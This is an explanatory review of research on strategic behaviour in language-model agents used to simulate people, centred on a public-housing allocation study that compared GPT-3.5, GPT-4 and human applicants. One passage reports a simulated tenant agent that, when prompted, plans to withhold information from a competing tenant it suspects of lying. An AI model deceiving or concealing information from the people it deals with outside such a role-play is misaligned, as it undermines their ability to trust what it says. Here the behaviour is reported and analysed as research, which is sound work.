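# Strategic behaviour across generations of language-model agents, and its effect on simulations of people

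## Language models as simulated people, and what counts as a strategic choice

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. Since the early 2020s, social scientists, economists and market researchers have used these models to play the parts of people, such as voters answering a questionnaire, shoppers comparing two laptops, or players in a bargaining game. An *agent* is a language model that a researcher has given a role, a situation and a set of actions to choose from.

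### How a model stands in for a person

To simulate a person with a language model, a researcher usually writes a profile (age, gender, education, perhaps income or political party), describes a situation, lists the permitted actions and asks what this person would do. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, also describe a second method, the "digital twin", in which the researcher supplies one real person's earlier survey answers or interview transcripts so that the agent represents that individual rather than a type.

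Suppose the profile describes a 45-year-old nurse who is selling a bicycle. A buyer offers £100, and the nurse can accept or wait a week. The model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of the text, and the software draws one. If "accept" has a probability of 0.7, a hundred draws give about seventy acceptances. If the researcher sets the software to always take the most likely continuation, all hundred answers are "accept". The researcher repeats the procedure over many profiles, counts the answers and treats the count as the behaviour of a simulated population.

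Early results encouraged the use of language models as simulated people. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), a paper on consumer research, reviews several of them. Horton (2023) ran agents through a hiring experiment about the minimum wage and the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum and the other has no say. The agents' answers broadly reproduced the human findings. Argyle and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 the backstories of real participants in the American National Election Study, and its answers correlated with the human answers at 0.90 to 0.94. In a laptop study by Brand and colleagues (2025), GPT-3.5's estimates of what people would pay for storage and memory were 64% to 90% of the human figures.

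Simulated respondents appeal to researchers partly because they are cheaper than human ones. They also do not tire of long questionnaires, and researchers hope to use them to study groups that are hard to recruit, or people who lived in the past. A more modest use is to pilot an experiment on agents, so that researchers can find instructions that are likely to be misread before they recruit people.

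Hullman and colleagues accept simulation for exploratory work but argue that a study meant to confirm a hypothesis still needs human data, because a simulation that resembles people in one setting may still be systematically wrong in another. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), Smith and colleagues at the Pew Research Center found that synthetic surveys estimate public opinion poorly.

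### Waiting, using other people, anticipating opponents

A choice is *strategic* when the chooser considers later opportunities or how others will act, as well as the options now available. This definition covers at least three abilities, and an agent may have one without the others.

Planning over time is the clearest kind of strategic choice. In *Ulysses and the Sirens*, Elster defines waiting as the capacity to refuse a favourable option in order to take a more favourable one later. He argues that natural selection lacks this capacity because it keeps each small improvement as it arises and so stops at a local optimum. People can turn an improvement down, and whether they should depends on the expected value of continuing to search. *Rationality Within Reason* (1992) gives this as the chance of finding a better option, times the value of finding it, minus the cost of the search.

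Suppose the nurse has a 40% chance of a £130 offer next week, and another week of advertising costs £5. If the £100 buyer will still be there, waiting gains an average of 0.4 × £30 − £5 = £7, so the nurse should wait. Now suppose the £100 buyer will walk away, and the nurse will get only £80 if the £130 offer doesn't come. Waiting is then worth an average of 0.4 × £130 + 0.6 × £80 − £5 = £95, so the nurse should take the £100. Because the better choice depends on the set-up, a count of how often agents wait does not by itself measure how well they plan.

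The nurse can also make use of what other people know or believe. Asking a friend what the bicycle is worth requires only a guess that the friend knows and is willing to say. Telling the buyer, falsely, that somebody else has offered £120 is harder, because the nurse has to guess what the buyer will believe and how the buyer will then act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* retells a story in which Cortez influenced his enemy's beliefs. He burned his ships where the Aztecs could see them, which left his soldiers unable to retreat and gave the Aztecs reason to think he was sure of victory.

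Anticipating an opponent adds a further difficulty, since the opponent is anticipating too. The same encyclopedia entry gives an example with three bridges. One is safe, one carries a 10% risk of death from falling rocks, and one a 20% risk from cobras. A traveller who isn't being pursued takes the safe bridge. Even if that bridge is a day's walk upstream, the traveller only has to weigh the walk against the risk from the rocks, which stays the same whatever the traveller decides. A fugitive also has to consider an armed pursuer waiting on the far bank. The pursuer will expect the fugitive to take the safe bridge because it is the obvious choice, but can also expect the fugitive to think of that, and so on without end.

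The fugitive should choose at random, which on the entry's figures means taking the safe bridge about 30% of the time, the rocks 33% and the cobras 37%. This gives a survival chance of just under 60% whichever bridge the pursuer guards. An agent that always returns its most likely answer cannot play this way, however well it reasons, and an opponent who learns that answer will wait at that bridge.

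Game theorists usually reserve the word "strategic" for situations like the fugitive's. In that stricter sense, the nurse who waits for a better price is not acting strategically if the buyers come and go regardless of what the nurse does. Studies of language models often use the wider sense, so a finding that newer agents wait more often does not show whether they also anticipate opponents better.

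### Bounded rationality and steps of reasoning

Few people would work out the odds for the bridges, or even for the bicycle. *Bounded rationality* is decision-making with limited attention, information and computation, often by rules of thumb. *Bounded Rationality* (Wheeler, 2024) recounts that Herbert Simon introduced the term in 1957 as shorthand for a proposal to replace the perfectly rational actor of economic theory with one whose mental powers are limited. A nurse with such limits might decide beforehand to accept anything over £90. Simon called this satisficing, which means searching only until an option is good enough, whereas an optimiser continues until further search is no longer worthwhile.

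*Rationality Within Reason* points out that the two rules can stop at the same place for different reasons and using different information. An observer who sees only the sale can't tell which rule produced it. We may call this *apparent rationality*, meaning that the sale looks sensible to a judge or by a formal standard, whatever process produced it.

The *level-k* model is the usual way to describe limited reasoning in choices that depend on other people. It ranks players by how many steps they reason about others. A level-0 player does not think about the others. A level-1 player chooses the best response to level-0 players, a level-2 player chooses the best response to level-1 players, and so on.

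A guessing game illustrates the levels. Players each pick a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Players who ignore each other and guess anywhere in the range will average about 50. A level-1 player expects this and guesses two-thirds of 50, about 33. A level-2 player expects everyone else to guess about 33, and so guesses about 22. The guess at level k is 50 × (2/3)^k, which shrinks towards 0 as k increases.

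Zero is also the game's equilibrium, the only guess that nobody would want to change if everybody made it. A player can also arrive at 0 without assuming anything about how level-0 players guess. The average cannot exceed 100, so no guess above 67 makes sense. If nobody guesses above 67, no guess above 44 makes sense, and repeating this reasoning rules out every guess except 0.

But the equilibrium guess of 0 can lose. If one player guesses 0 and nine guess 33, the average is 29.7 and the target is 19.8, so the nine are closer. A guess of 22 in place of the 0 would have won. A guess can be judged by whether theory prescribes it for perfectly rational players, whether it wins against the people actually playing, or whether a typical person would make it. An agent can meet any one of these standards and fail the other two, and a simulation of ordinary people needs agents that meet the third.

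Researchers do not always distinguish how well an agent plays from how closely it resembles people. Hullman and colleagues describe several studies that compared agents' choices with the predictions of economic theory and treated agreement as a sign of a good simulation. In many of these comparisons, the models conformed to theory better than people do. Agreement with theory is evidence about how well an agent plays, but if people depart from the theory, it is also evidence that the agent does not resemble them.

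### What it means for a simulation to be faithful

*Simulation fidelity* is how closely the choices of simulated people match those of the real people they represent. Measuring it requires a *human baseline*, which is data from real people who faced the same task, and a decision about which feature of the data has to match. Different features can lead to conflicting conclusions about fidelity.

If a hundred people receive the bicycle offer, seventy might accept and thirty wait, while a hundred agents given the same offer all accept. The most common choice is the same in both groups, so a researcher who only wants to know what people usually do gets the right answer. But the agents overstate the share who accept by thirty percentage points and leave out the people who wait. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports a real case of this pattern, in which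 synthetic survey respondents portray some answers as nearly universal.

Experimenters often care less about how many people make a choice than about how a change in conditions affects that number. Suppose the buyer raises the offer and acceptances among the hundred people rise from 70 to 85, an effect of 15 points. All hundred agents had already accepted the lower offer, so acceptances cannot rise and the simulated effect is zero. A different model might go from 20 acceptances to 35, which matches the human effect exactly while predicting the wrong majority choice at both offers.

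Much of the published validation tests whether agents reproduce the effects found in human experiments. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) rebuilds published experiments, runs agents through them and compares the resulting effects with the human findings one hypothesis at a time. In the largest exercise that Hullman and colleagues cite, which covered 156 studies, models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects. Depending on the model, however, agents also showed significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. Such simulations are therefore of doubtful use to a researcher who does not already know which effects are real.

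When the agents are digital twins, researchers can also test whether each one answers like the person it is modelled on. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 such studies with 164 outcomes. Its accuracy score is 1 minus the average gap between twin and person, as a fraction of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the score is 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748, compared with 0.629 for random answers and 0.734 for the same model with no personal information. The correlation between twins and their originals, which measures whether the twins capture who answers higher than whom, gives a very different impression from the accuracy score, averaging only about 0.20.

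The last meaning of fidelity concerns how an agent reaches a decision. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought*, call this reasoning fidelity, and want agents whose beliefs form and change as people's do. One objection is that people often invent their reasons after deciding. They reply that even imperfect human justifications rest on memory, values and some understanding of cause and effect, whereas a model can produce a fluent rationale that rests on none of these.

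How much this matters depends on the use. Someone who wants only the share of sellers who accept £100 can ignore how the agents reached their decisions. The process matters more for predicting what sellers will do under an untried rule, because agents that reach the right answer in the wrong way may not reach it once the rule changes. It also matters in simulations that run over many rounds. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared how agents and matched people changed their opinions. The agents deviated significantly from people unless they began with realistic opinions, and the match grew steadily worse as their starting opinions became less realistic. Each round of a long simulation sets the starting point for the next, so an early error may cause later ones even if the final totals look plausible.

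### What changes from one model generation to the next

A *model generation* is a release in a developer's line of models, such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-5.2. Several things change at once between releases, and three of them affect simulated behaviour.

Developers begin with a *base model*, trained only to predict text. Given a question, it may continue with an answer, more questions or a quarrel on an internet forum, since all of these follow questions in its training text. Developers can make the base model larger, or train it on more text with more computing power. *Post-training* is later training that makes the model follow instructions, act as an assistant or reason step by step. Developers typically show the model examples of good answers, then reward answers that score well with human raters or automatic checks. *Inference-time reasoning* is text that a model generates to work through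 a problem before it answers. It lets an agent in the nurse's place write out the calculation about waiting instead of accepting or refusing straight away.

Each of these might shift simulated choices in a different direction. A larger base model may represent more precisely how different people talk about money. Rewards for preferred answers may concentrate probability on one respectable reply, which would turn seventy acceptances into a hundred. Worked arithmetic may lead to a correct choice that few sellers would make.

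Comparing two releases of a language model cannot show which of several differences between them changed the agents' behaviour. If three features can each be old or new, there are eight possible combinations, and two releases cover only two of them. An early study of public housing found GPT-4 agents more strategic than GPT-3.5 agents, but that comparison alone could not show whether size, post-training or something else was responsible.

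Separating the effects of scale, assistant training and reasoning requires models that differ in only one of these respects. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) isolates scale by using 85 models that share an architecture and training text but differ in the amount of computation used to train them, from 10^18 to 10^20 arithmetic operations. The drawback is that all 85 are tiny compared with commercial models. The corresponding test for assistant training compares a base model with its post-trained version, and the test for reasoning runs one model on the same task with reasoning on and off.

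## The public-housing experiment that compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and people

The claim that newer agents are more strategic, and so simulate ordinary people less well, comes from a study of public housing. In *SRAP-Agent*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2024) built a simulation to compare rules a city might use to allocate scarce rental homes. Economic models of such rules tend to assume that applicants are fully informed and rational. Ji and colleagues wanted more realistic applicants, so they had a language model play each one. They compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people and chose GPT-3.5 for most of their simulations.

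### How the simulated queue works

The simulation has 51 tenants and 28 homes. Rents, home sizes and the tenants' basic characteristics are based on public government statistics. A language model generated details that these statistics lack, such as whether a tenant likes balconies or dislikes noise.

Tenants and homes enter the system in rounds. A policy sets how many of each enter per round, how many queues there are and who goes first. One policy has three queues, for large, medium and small homes. The default order is first come, first served, and some variants put vulnerable households at the front. When a tenant's turn comes, the agent sees the available homes and picks one or passes. Each tenant has a limited number of chances to choose.

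A tenant who has picked a home learns facts about it that the listing left out, much as a real tenant would on a viewing, and can share them with everybody. Tenants can also send each other private messages. Before a tenant writes one, the software has the model update the tenant's memory with what it has learned about the homes and how much it trusts the recipient.

Ji and colleagues score each policy on satisfaction and fairness. A tenant's satisfaction with a home is

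U = W × U_objective + U_subjective.

U_objective comes from a fixed table of points for features such as a lift or the direction the home faces, and W is the weight the tenant puts on each feature. U_subjective is the agent's own rating of the home. The policy's social welfare is the sum of U over all tenants. One fairness measure counts pairs of households in which the larger family has the smaller home.

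The agents supply both W and U_subjective, so replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 changes the measure of welfare as well as the agents' choices. If measured welfare fell after the replacement, the tenants might have got worse homes, or GPT-4 might just rate the same homes lower.

### John's two remaining chances

The evidence that GPT-4 is more strategic is an example in the paper's appendix. In it, John is 50, married with one child, and likes modern, high-tech flats. The prompt offers him four homes and tells him he has two more chances to choose.

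GPT-3.5's answer is that all four homes are good choices because they are within budget, have lifts and are large enough. GPT-4's answer also includes the prices, lifts and high floors as advantages, but then lists faults: the homes seem to lack a separate kitchen, the listings contain no mention of technology, and there may be no gym nearby. Its conclusion is that John may prefer to wait for something more suitable, since he has two more opportunities.

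Ji and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-4 has an extra ability, and they list its strategies as "waiting for opportunities, requesting assistance, and mitigating risks". GPT-4's answer is strategic in the wide sense, because it gives later opportunities as a reason for passing now. But the appendix doesn't count how often each model waited, and a single answer is only one of many that a model could have given.

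The two answers also differ on how good the homes are. An agent that finds nothing wrong with any of the four has little reason to wait, however well it can plan. Elsewhere in the appendix, Ji and colleagues remark that GPT-3.5 is insensitive to information about the housing environment. So GPT-4 may have waited mainly because it was more sensitive to the listings.

An experimenter could test the two explanations by telling both agents exactly how much each home is worth to John and then varying the number of chances he has left. An agent that plans should turn down more homes when more chances remain, while one that is merely fussy would turn down the same homes however many remain.

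### When waiting pays

Whether John should wait depends on what he can expect later. Suppose a tenant gets one offer per round, each offer is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 10, and a refused offer never comes back. The tenant now has an offer worth 6.

If one chance remains after this one, a tenant who refuses the 6 must take whatever comes next, which is worth 5 on average, so the tenant should accept.

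If there are two chances left, a tenant who refuses now can refuse once more. Half the time, the next offer will be above 5, and the tenant should take it. Such offers are worth 7.5 on average. The other half of the time, the tenant should pass and take the last offer, worth 5 on average. Continuing is worth 0.5 × 7.5 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.25, so the tenant should refuse the offer of 6.

The same reasoning works for any number of chances. If V(n) is the value of continuing with n chances left, then

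V(n + 1) = 5 + V(n)² / 20.

A third chance raises the value to about 6.95 and a fourth to about 7.42. Each extra chance adds less than the one before, so having many chances left justifies being choosy but not holding out for a perfect home.

Small changes to the set-up can reverse the advice. If each further round costs the tenant 0.5, perhaps in extra rent elsewhere, one more chance is worth 4.5 and two chances are worth 5 + 4.5²/20 − 0.5, or about 5.5, so the tenant should now accept the 6.

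A shortage of homes also makes waiting less attractive. With 28 homes for 51 tenants and one household per home, at least 23 households must go without. In the third row of the table below, each later round has only a 50% chance of offering a home. In the last row, the tenant instead has four new homes to choose from in each round, as John had, and needs only one of them to be good.

| What the tenant faces | Value of one more chance | Value of two more chances | Best response to a 6 |
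|---|---|---|---|
| One offer per round, no cost of waiting | 5.0 | 6.25 | Refuse with two chances left, accept with one |
| One offer per round, waiting costs 0.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | Accept |
| One offer per round, 50% chance that no home is left | 2.5 | 3.9 | Accept |
| Four new homes per round, no cost of waiting | 8.0 | 8.7 | Refuse |

Ji and colleagues show only an abridged prompt, and the part they show gives no information about what later homes might be like or what John would lose by waiting. The phrase "two more chances" is also ambiguous. It could mean two after this one, as GPT-4's answer seems to assume, or it could include the present choice. On the second reading, John has only one chance left after this round, which changes the decision in the first row of the table from refusing to accepting.

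So we can't tell from the example whether GPT-4 gave John good advice. Its answer mentions the remaining chances, but it doesn't weigh them against the homes on offer. A tenant who followed the rule "pass if you have chances left and can find a fault" would give much the same answer, and would do badly whenever waiting was harmful.

### What the judges rated

Ji and colleagues also had human judges compare the agents' answers with people's and rate which was more rational. The judges chose GPT-4's answer in 49.1% of pairs and the person's in 20.6%, with no winner in the other 30.3%. For GPT-3.5, the corresponding figures were 30.2%, 26.6% and 43.2%. Excluding pairs with no winner, GPT-4's answer was rated more rational about 70% of the time and GPT-3.5's about 53%.

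Ji and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 is about as smart as people, and that GPT-4 is better suited to simulating more intelligent applicants who can use the policy's rules to their own advantage. They wanted to simulate ordinary applicants, so they preferred GPT-3.5.

The ratings are good evidence that GPT-4's answers looked more sensible to the judges, but much weaker evidence about which model chooses as people do, because two different choices can be equally rational. For example, people might usually take a small flat near work because they hate commuting, while an agent usually takes a large flat further out because it gives more weight to space. A judge could find both choices reasonable and rate them equally every time, even though a simulation using the agent would fill the wrong homes.

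Conversely, an agent might make the same choice as a person and still be rated higher because it explained the choice better. If the judges read explanations like the ones displayed for John, GPT-4's longer list of considerations could have given it this advantage.

Asking judges about realism instead of rationality doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *GATSim* (2025), a simulation of urban travel, had a language model judge whether agents or human annotators made more realistic decisions in 50 scenarios. The judge preferred the agents in 23 scenarios and the humans in 20, with 7 ties. The paper attributes the agents' slight lead to their ability to process long activity histories and event logs, which the annotators struggled to do. But real travellers have limited attention too, so if a judge marks people down for overlooking things, an agent can score well on realism because it overlooks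 less than a real traveller would.

The appendix calls its comparison a Turing test. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) describes a Turing test as asking people whether they can tell a model's output from a human's. An agent that was consistently more rational than people would do well with the judges in the housing study, but a careful judge in a real Turing test could use that difference to identify it.

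Relying on judges was common at the time. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 social simulations that used language models (*SRAP-Agent* isn't one of them). Researchers relied solely on subjective assessments in 15 of these, and used them as the only primary form of validation in 22. Larooij and Törnberg point out that untrained people are bad at recognising AI-written text, and that researchers can easily design a test that even poor simulations will pass. Ji and colleagues did more than many of their contemporaries because they also compared the agents' decisions with people's statistically.

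### What the t-tests can show

The statistical comparison comes closer to measuring simulation fidelity because it compares the decisions themselves. Ji and colleagues ran a t-test between each model's decisions and those of people, which gave p-values of 0.904 for GPT-3.5 and 0.043 for GPT-4. They treat a p-value above 0.05 as a sign that two distributions are consistent, so they conclude that GPT-3.5 resembles people and that GPT-4 resembles them less.

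In a t-test, the p-value is the probability of getting a gap between the samples at least as large as the one observed if the two groups had the same true average. A value of 0.904 therefore means that a gap this large would be very common even if GPT-3.5 and people had the same true average, not that GPT-3.5 is 90% similar to people.

The p-value also depends on how much data there is. Suppose that 60% of people and 70% of agents accept an offer. The p-value is about 0.29 with 50 answers from each group, and about 0.001 with 500 from each. A researcher who treated a high p-value as proof of similarity could make any simulation look faithful by collecting very little data. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) is a guide to misinterpretations of this kind.

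Reporting the size of the gap and the range of gaps that the data allow would be more informative. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of how people interpret such results, finds that readers who see confidence intervals are less likely to make definitive statements about whether an effect exists. In the example with 50 answers per group, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −9 to +29 percentage points, which is too wide to conclude that the agents matched the people. The appendix gives the two p-values without the averages, the spreads or the number of decisions, so a reader can't work out the interval for the housing study.

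If both tests used similar numbers of decisions with similar spreads, the p-values imply that GPT-3.5's average was closer to the human average than GPT-4's was. In a large sample, GPT-3.5's p-value of 0.904 corresponds to a gap of about 0.12 standard errors, and GPT-4's p-value of 0.043 to a gap of about 2.0. But 0.043 is only just below the usual threshold of 0.05. With slightly less data, the same gap for GPT-4 would have given a p-value above the threshold, and by the rule that Ji and colleagues used, both models would have counted as consistent with people.

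The t-test also has a problem that more data would not fix, because it compares only averages. If half of a group of people rate a home 2 and the other half rate it 8, their average is 5. If every agent rates it 5, a t-test will show no difference, even though no agent gave a rating that any person gave. This matters a great deal in a queue, because the people who rate the home 8 will take it and the rest will leave it for somebody else, whereas the agents will all do the same thing.

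A t-test may also be the wrong tool for this kind of decision. *Does Differentially Private Synthetic Data Lead to Synthetic Discoveries?* describes the standard version as valid for independent samples that follow normal distributions with equal variances. Picking one of four homes, or passing, is a choice among categories, and averaging the homes' numbers would be meaningless because they are only labels. A chi-squared test, which compares how many people and agents made each choice, suits such data better.

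*Who is More Bayesian* (2025) compares people with several GPT models on experiments in which subjects draw conclusions from samples of balls. GPT-4 and people had similar average efficiency scores (96.0% and 96.5%), but their behaviour differed. The analysis found three types of decision-maker among the people and only one among the GPT-4 subjects.

The same experiments are evidence against treating GPT-3.5 as generally human-like. It scored 84.9% on efficiency and 59.4% on accuracy, while people scored 81.9% on accuracy. An older model may be close to people on a housing choice and well below them on a probability problem, so researchers have to check its resemblance to people for each task.

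### Asking for help and hiding information

Besides waiting, Ji and colleagues credit GPT-4 with two other strategies, one of which is asking for help. But the paper's example of an agent asking friends for help appears to come from a GPT-3.5 simulation. If so, the older model could also do this, at least when the software let it send messages. GPT-4 might still ask more often or choose better people to ask. To find out, a researcher would have to count each model's requests in the same situations.

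The appendix also shows an agent withholding information. Emma tells James that House 1 is affordable and that House 2 has very poor surroundings. In the memory step, James's agent records that Emma is a competitor who may be giving false information. It accepts her claim about House 1, which matches its memory of the low rent, but suspects she wants to put James off House 2. It plans to talk about House 1's good points and not mention House 2. James's message only thanks Emma and promises to consider her advice about House 1.

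This looks more sophisticated than waiting, because the agent has to consider what Emma wants and why she might lie. But the researchers prompt the agent to plan whether to be honest, so the example shows that the model can work out a suspicious reply when prompted to consider one, not how often it would think of deceiving a competitor unprompted.

It also isn't clear that the messages affected who got which home. Ji and colleagues ran the simulation with and without the step where tenants collect information from each other. Average waiting time was 4.20 rounds with it and 4.00 without, and social welfare was 330.75 with it and 332.00 without. They suggest that false information and self-interest may have reduced the collective benefit. That may be right, but the difference in welfare is under 0.4%, which is smaller than the margin of variation around the welfare figure in most of the other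 settings they report.

Memory had a greater effect. In another comparison, adding the memory step shortened the average wait from 2.94 rounds to 1.88 and reduced the number of pairs in which the larger family had the smaller home from 342 to 193.5. Total welfare fell slightly, from 431.80 to 425.05. Changing the software around a model can therefore alter the results considerably, so a difference between two simulations may not be due to the model alone.

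### Where the study used GPT-4 after all

Ji and colleagues switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 for a case study on housing quality, because GPT-3.5 took too little account of the descriptions of the homes. The case study compared standard homes with two alternatives. In one, the homes were half the size and twice as numerous, at the same rent per unit of area. In the other, shared bathrooms replaced private ones.

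Nearly all the low-income tenants chose a home when homes were small and cheap, but only half did when better decoration raised the price. High-income tenants cared more about quality. Halving the size reduced the share of them who chose a home by 9.1%, and none chose a home with a shared bathroom.

These results are plausible, but they come from small groups. The high-income group is the top fifth of the 51 tenants, or about ten people. One tenant out of eleven changing their mind would produce a fall of 9.1%. A group in which nobody accepts a shared bathroom may also be more uniform than real high earners, some of whom would presumably accept one if the rent were low enough.

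The switch to GPT-4 also complicates the preference for GPT-3.5. An agent that ignores bathrooms can't represent people who care about them, even if judges rate its answers and a person's as equally rational. By switching, Ji and colleagues in effect accepted that the better model for simulating people depends on what the policy changes.

They also compared the simulation with theory. Raising k, one of the waiting list's settings, from 2 to 3, 4 and 5 increased welfare by 2.4%, 5.1% and 11.8%. A theoretical model by Chen and colleagues (2018) predicts increases of 1.5%, 6.1% and 10%. The agreement is fairly close, but the results in another table in the appendix are less consistent. There, increasing k from 2 to 3 lowers welfare from 420.3 to 399.0 at one value of the list's other setting, raises it from 409.1 to 425.8 at a second, and leaves it almost unchanged at a third.

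Even perfect agreement with Chen's model wouldn't show that the agents behave like real tenants, because the model is itself a theory. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) describes a related mistake, in which researchers check that individual agents are believable and then treat the whole simulation as validated. A city choosing between two queueing rules mainly needs to know whether the rules differ in the simulation as they do in reality, and convincing answers from John and James don't establish that.

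### Later work on housing and allocation

No one appears to have replicated the housing comparison with later models. A useful replication would give the same listings to several generations of agents and to people who resemble housing applicants, since some real applicants may be quite strategic. It would vary the number of chances left and how much applicants lose by waiting, and could then compare the share who wait in each condition.

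Related studies suggest that the difference in planning was not unique to GPT-4. In *Behavioral Generative Agents for Energy Operations* (2025), for example, several newer models beat a rule that takes the best immediate reward and came close to the optimal plan.

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) is the closest later study of allocation. Its agents take part in job matching, high-school admissions and the allocation of nursery places. Depending on the market, they either negotiate freely or submit a ranking of what they want, and a fixed procedure makes the matches from these rankings. Under one such procedure, deferred acceptance, an applicant can never do better by submitting a false ranking. People often submit one anyway, because they don't see this or don't trust the procedure.

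Hoshino and colleagues found that agents told the truth at substantially higher rates than people in comparable experiments. Deferred acceptance guarantees that honesty is the best strategy, so the agents played better than people under it but resembled them less. The agents were also more truthful than people under a modified version without that guarantee. A third procedure, which has the guarantee, did not always produce more truth-telling than the modified version. If the agents had worked out when honesty is the best strategy, their truth-telling should have depended more on the guarantee. Some of it may instead be a habit of answering truthfully regardless of the rules.

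*Simulating Tenant Responses to Energy Policy Interventions with Transaction-Cost-Aware LLM Agent* (2026) simulates how Dutch social-housing tenants would respond to energy renovations of their homes, and compares GPT-3.5 with survey data. The researchers built profiles from earlier survey research on what puts tenants off a renovation and what attracts them to it, and had the model consider the burden, uncertainty and personal gain before it answered. These additions substantially reduced GPT-3.5-turbo's average error compared with a version that had no profile. Even the model that Ji and colleagues found so close to people therefore benefited from information about the particular people it was meant to represent. The study also recommends checking the distribution of answers and the agents' performance on individual questions, because a good overall average can conceal errors in both.

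## Waiting and asking for help in later models

Ji and colleagues credited GPT-4 with waiting for better homes and asking for help. Later models could do more of one and less of the other. Most of the evidence comes from tests designed for other purposes, only some of which include people.

### When to stop looking

In an *optimal stopping* problem, someone has to decide when to stop searching or investing and settle for what they have. The best-known example is the secretary problem, in which an employer meets candidates one at a time and must accept or reject each before meeting the next.

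In *The Art of Knowing When to Stop* (2024), Zhang and Zhao had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 play a stopping game and compared them with 210 people who had played it in an earlier experiment. The player has ten steps and a supply of crystals. At each step, the player either collects points from a crystal or tries to fuse two into a more valuable one. A fusion earns nothing immediately and may fail, so the best plan is to fuse for a while, then collect for the rest of the game.

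Suppose the best crystal is worth r points, a fusion succeeds with probability p, and a success multiplies the value by w. With m steps left, collecting every time earns m × r. Fusing once and then collecting earns an average of (m − 1) × r × (1 + p(w − 1)). Fusing is therefore better when

(m − 1) × p × (w − 1) > 1.

If fusions work 80% of the time and triple the value, p(w − 1) is 1.6, and a fusion is worthwhile even with one step left for collecting. If they work 20% of the time and increase the value by half, p(w − 1) is 0.1. The player would then need ten later steps to break even and has at most nine, so the player should never fuse.

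| Chance that a fusion works | Value after a success | Best number of steps to fuse | People's most common choice | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | × 3 | 9 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| 80% | × 1.5 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 20% | × 3 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| 20% | × 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 3 |

GPT-4 looked more like a planner than GPT-3.5 did. It mostly switched once, as about 80% of people did, while GPT-3.5 often went back and forth. But GPT-4 switched after five or six steps whether it was best to switch after nine steps or zero. The most common switching point among people changed with the best one, although individuals varied a lot. Only 32% of people in the first condition and 18% in the last switched at the best point.

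The test of the models was small. GPT-3.5's rates of switching only once are all multiples of one-seventh, such as 14.3% (1/7) and 71.4% (5/7), which suggests that each model played only one set of seven rounds per condition.

Zhang and Zhao also tried giving the models the formula, an example of perfect play and the reasons behind it. The models then often switched at the right step, which shows that they could follow a solution but not that they would have found it themselves. They tended to start near the best step and drift away from it over the rounds, whereas people moved towards it.

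The human baseline also depends on practice. Goldstein, Suri and colleagues (2017), in *Learning in the Repeated Secretary Problem*, found that people who searched repeatedly from the same distribution came close to the best stopping rule after a few games. Someone choosing a council flat rarely gets that much practice, so an agent that matches experienced players may be too good at deciding when to stop to represent a housing applicant.

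No later stopping study appears to compare several generations of models with people, so it is unknown whether GPT-5 or its successors would stop closer to the best point in this game than GPT-4 did.

### Money now or more money later

A simpler kind of test gives the agent a choice between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. Both sums are known, so the agent doesn't have to predict what it would get by waiting, and the test measures patience more than planning.

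Two studies conflict on how patient models are compared with people. *LLM economicus?* (2024) found that every model it tested preferred early money more strongly than people do. *Artificial Finance* (2025) found that seven models clustered at the patient end of data from 53 countries. The studies used different sets of models and different human data, so their results don't show that models became more patient in between.

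Some of the patience in the second study is also implausible. Answers from GPT-4.1, o3-mini and two other models implied that money becomes more valuable the longer it is delayed. A saver with these preferences would give up some money to receive the rest later.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) tested how models discount delayed rewards by having them choose between $1,000 now and various amounts 1 to 60 months later. GPT-4o's choices closely fitted *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward loses value quickly over a short delay and more slowly after that. The fit improved with model size.

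The usual formula values an amount x after a delay d at x / (1 + kd), where a larger k means less patience. For someone with a k of 0.1 per month, £120 in three months is worth about £92 now, so they would take £100 today instead. If both payments were a year later, the £120 would be worth £48 now and the £100 about £45, so they would plan to wait for the £120, then change their mind as the dates approached. Many experiments have found this inconsistency in people, so larger models may be becoming more human in this respect without becoming better planners.

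Models may also be imitating people deliberately. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reproduces a conversation in which a model, asked to explain its choices, said it had recognised a classic experiment and estimated what a typical person would answer. A model's account of its own workings is weak evidence, but if this account is accurate, the same model might behave differently in a housing queue that doesn't resemble a known experiment.

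### Gathering information before acting

Waiting can also be a way to learn more. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) gave 46 people and a wide range of models a game with four buttons. One button shows red 90% of the time, and the others 50%. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with up to three buttons blocked in any round, and then guesses which button is different.

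If button A shows red on its first press, the chance that A is the different one rises from 25% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 3 × 0.5), or 37.5%. The best strategy is to always press the available button that is most likely to be the different one.

The game separates choosing evidence from using it. Guiomar and colleagues calculated how often the best possible guess from the results of each player's button presses would have been right. A player who was right less often than that had misused the evidence. The gap between the best-guess rate and perfect play came from pressing the wrong buttons.

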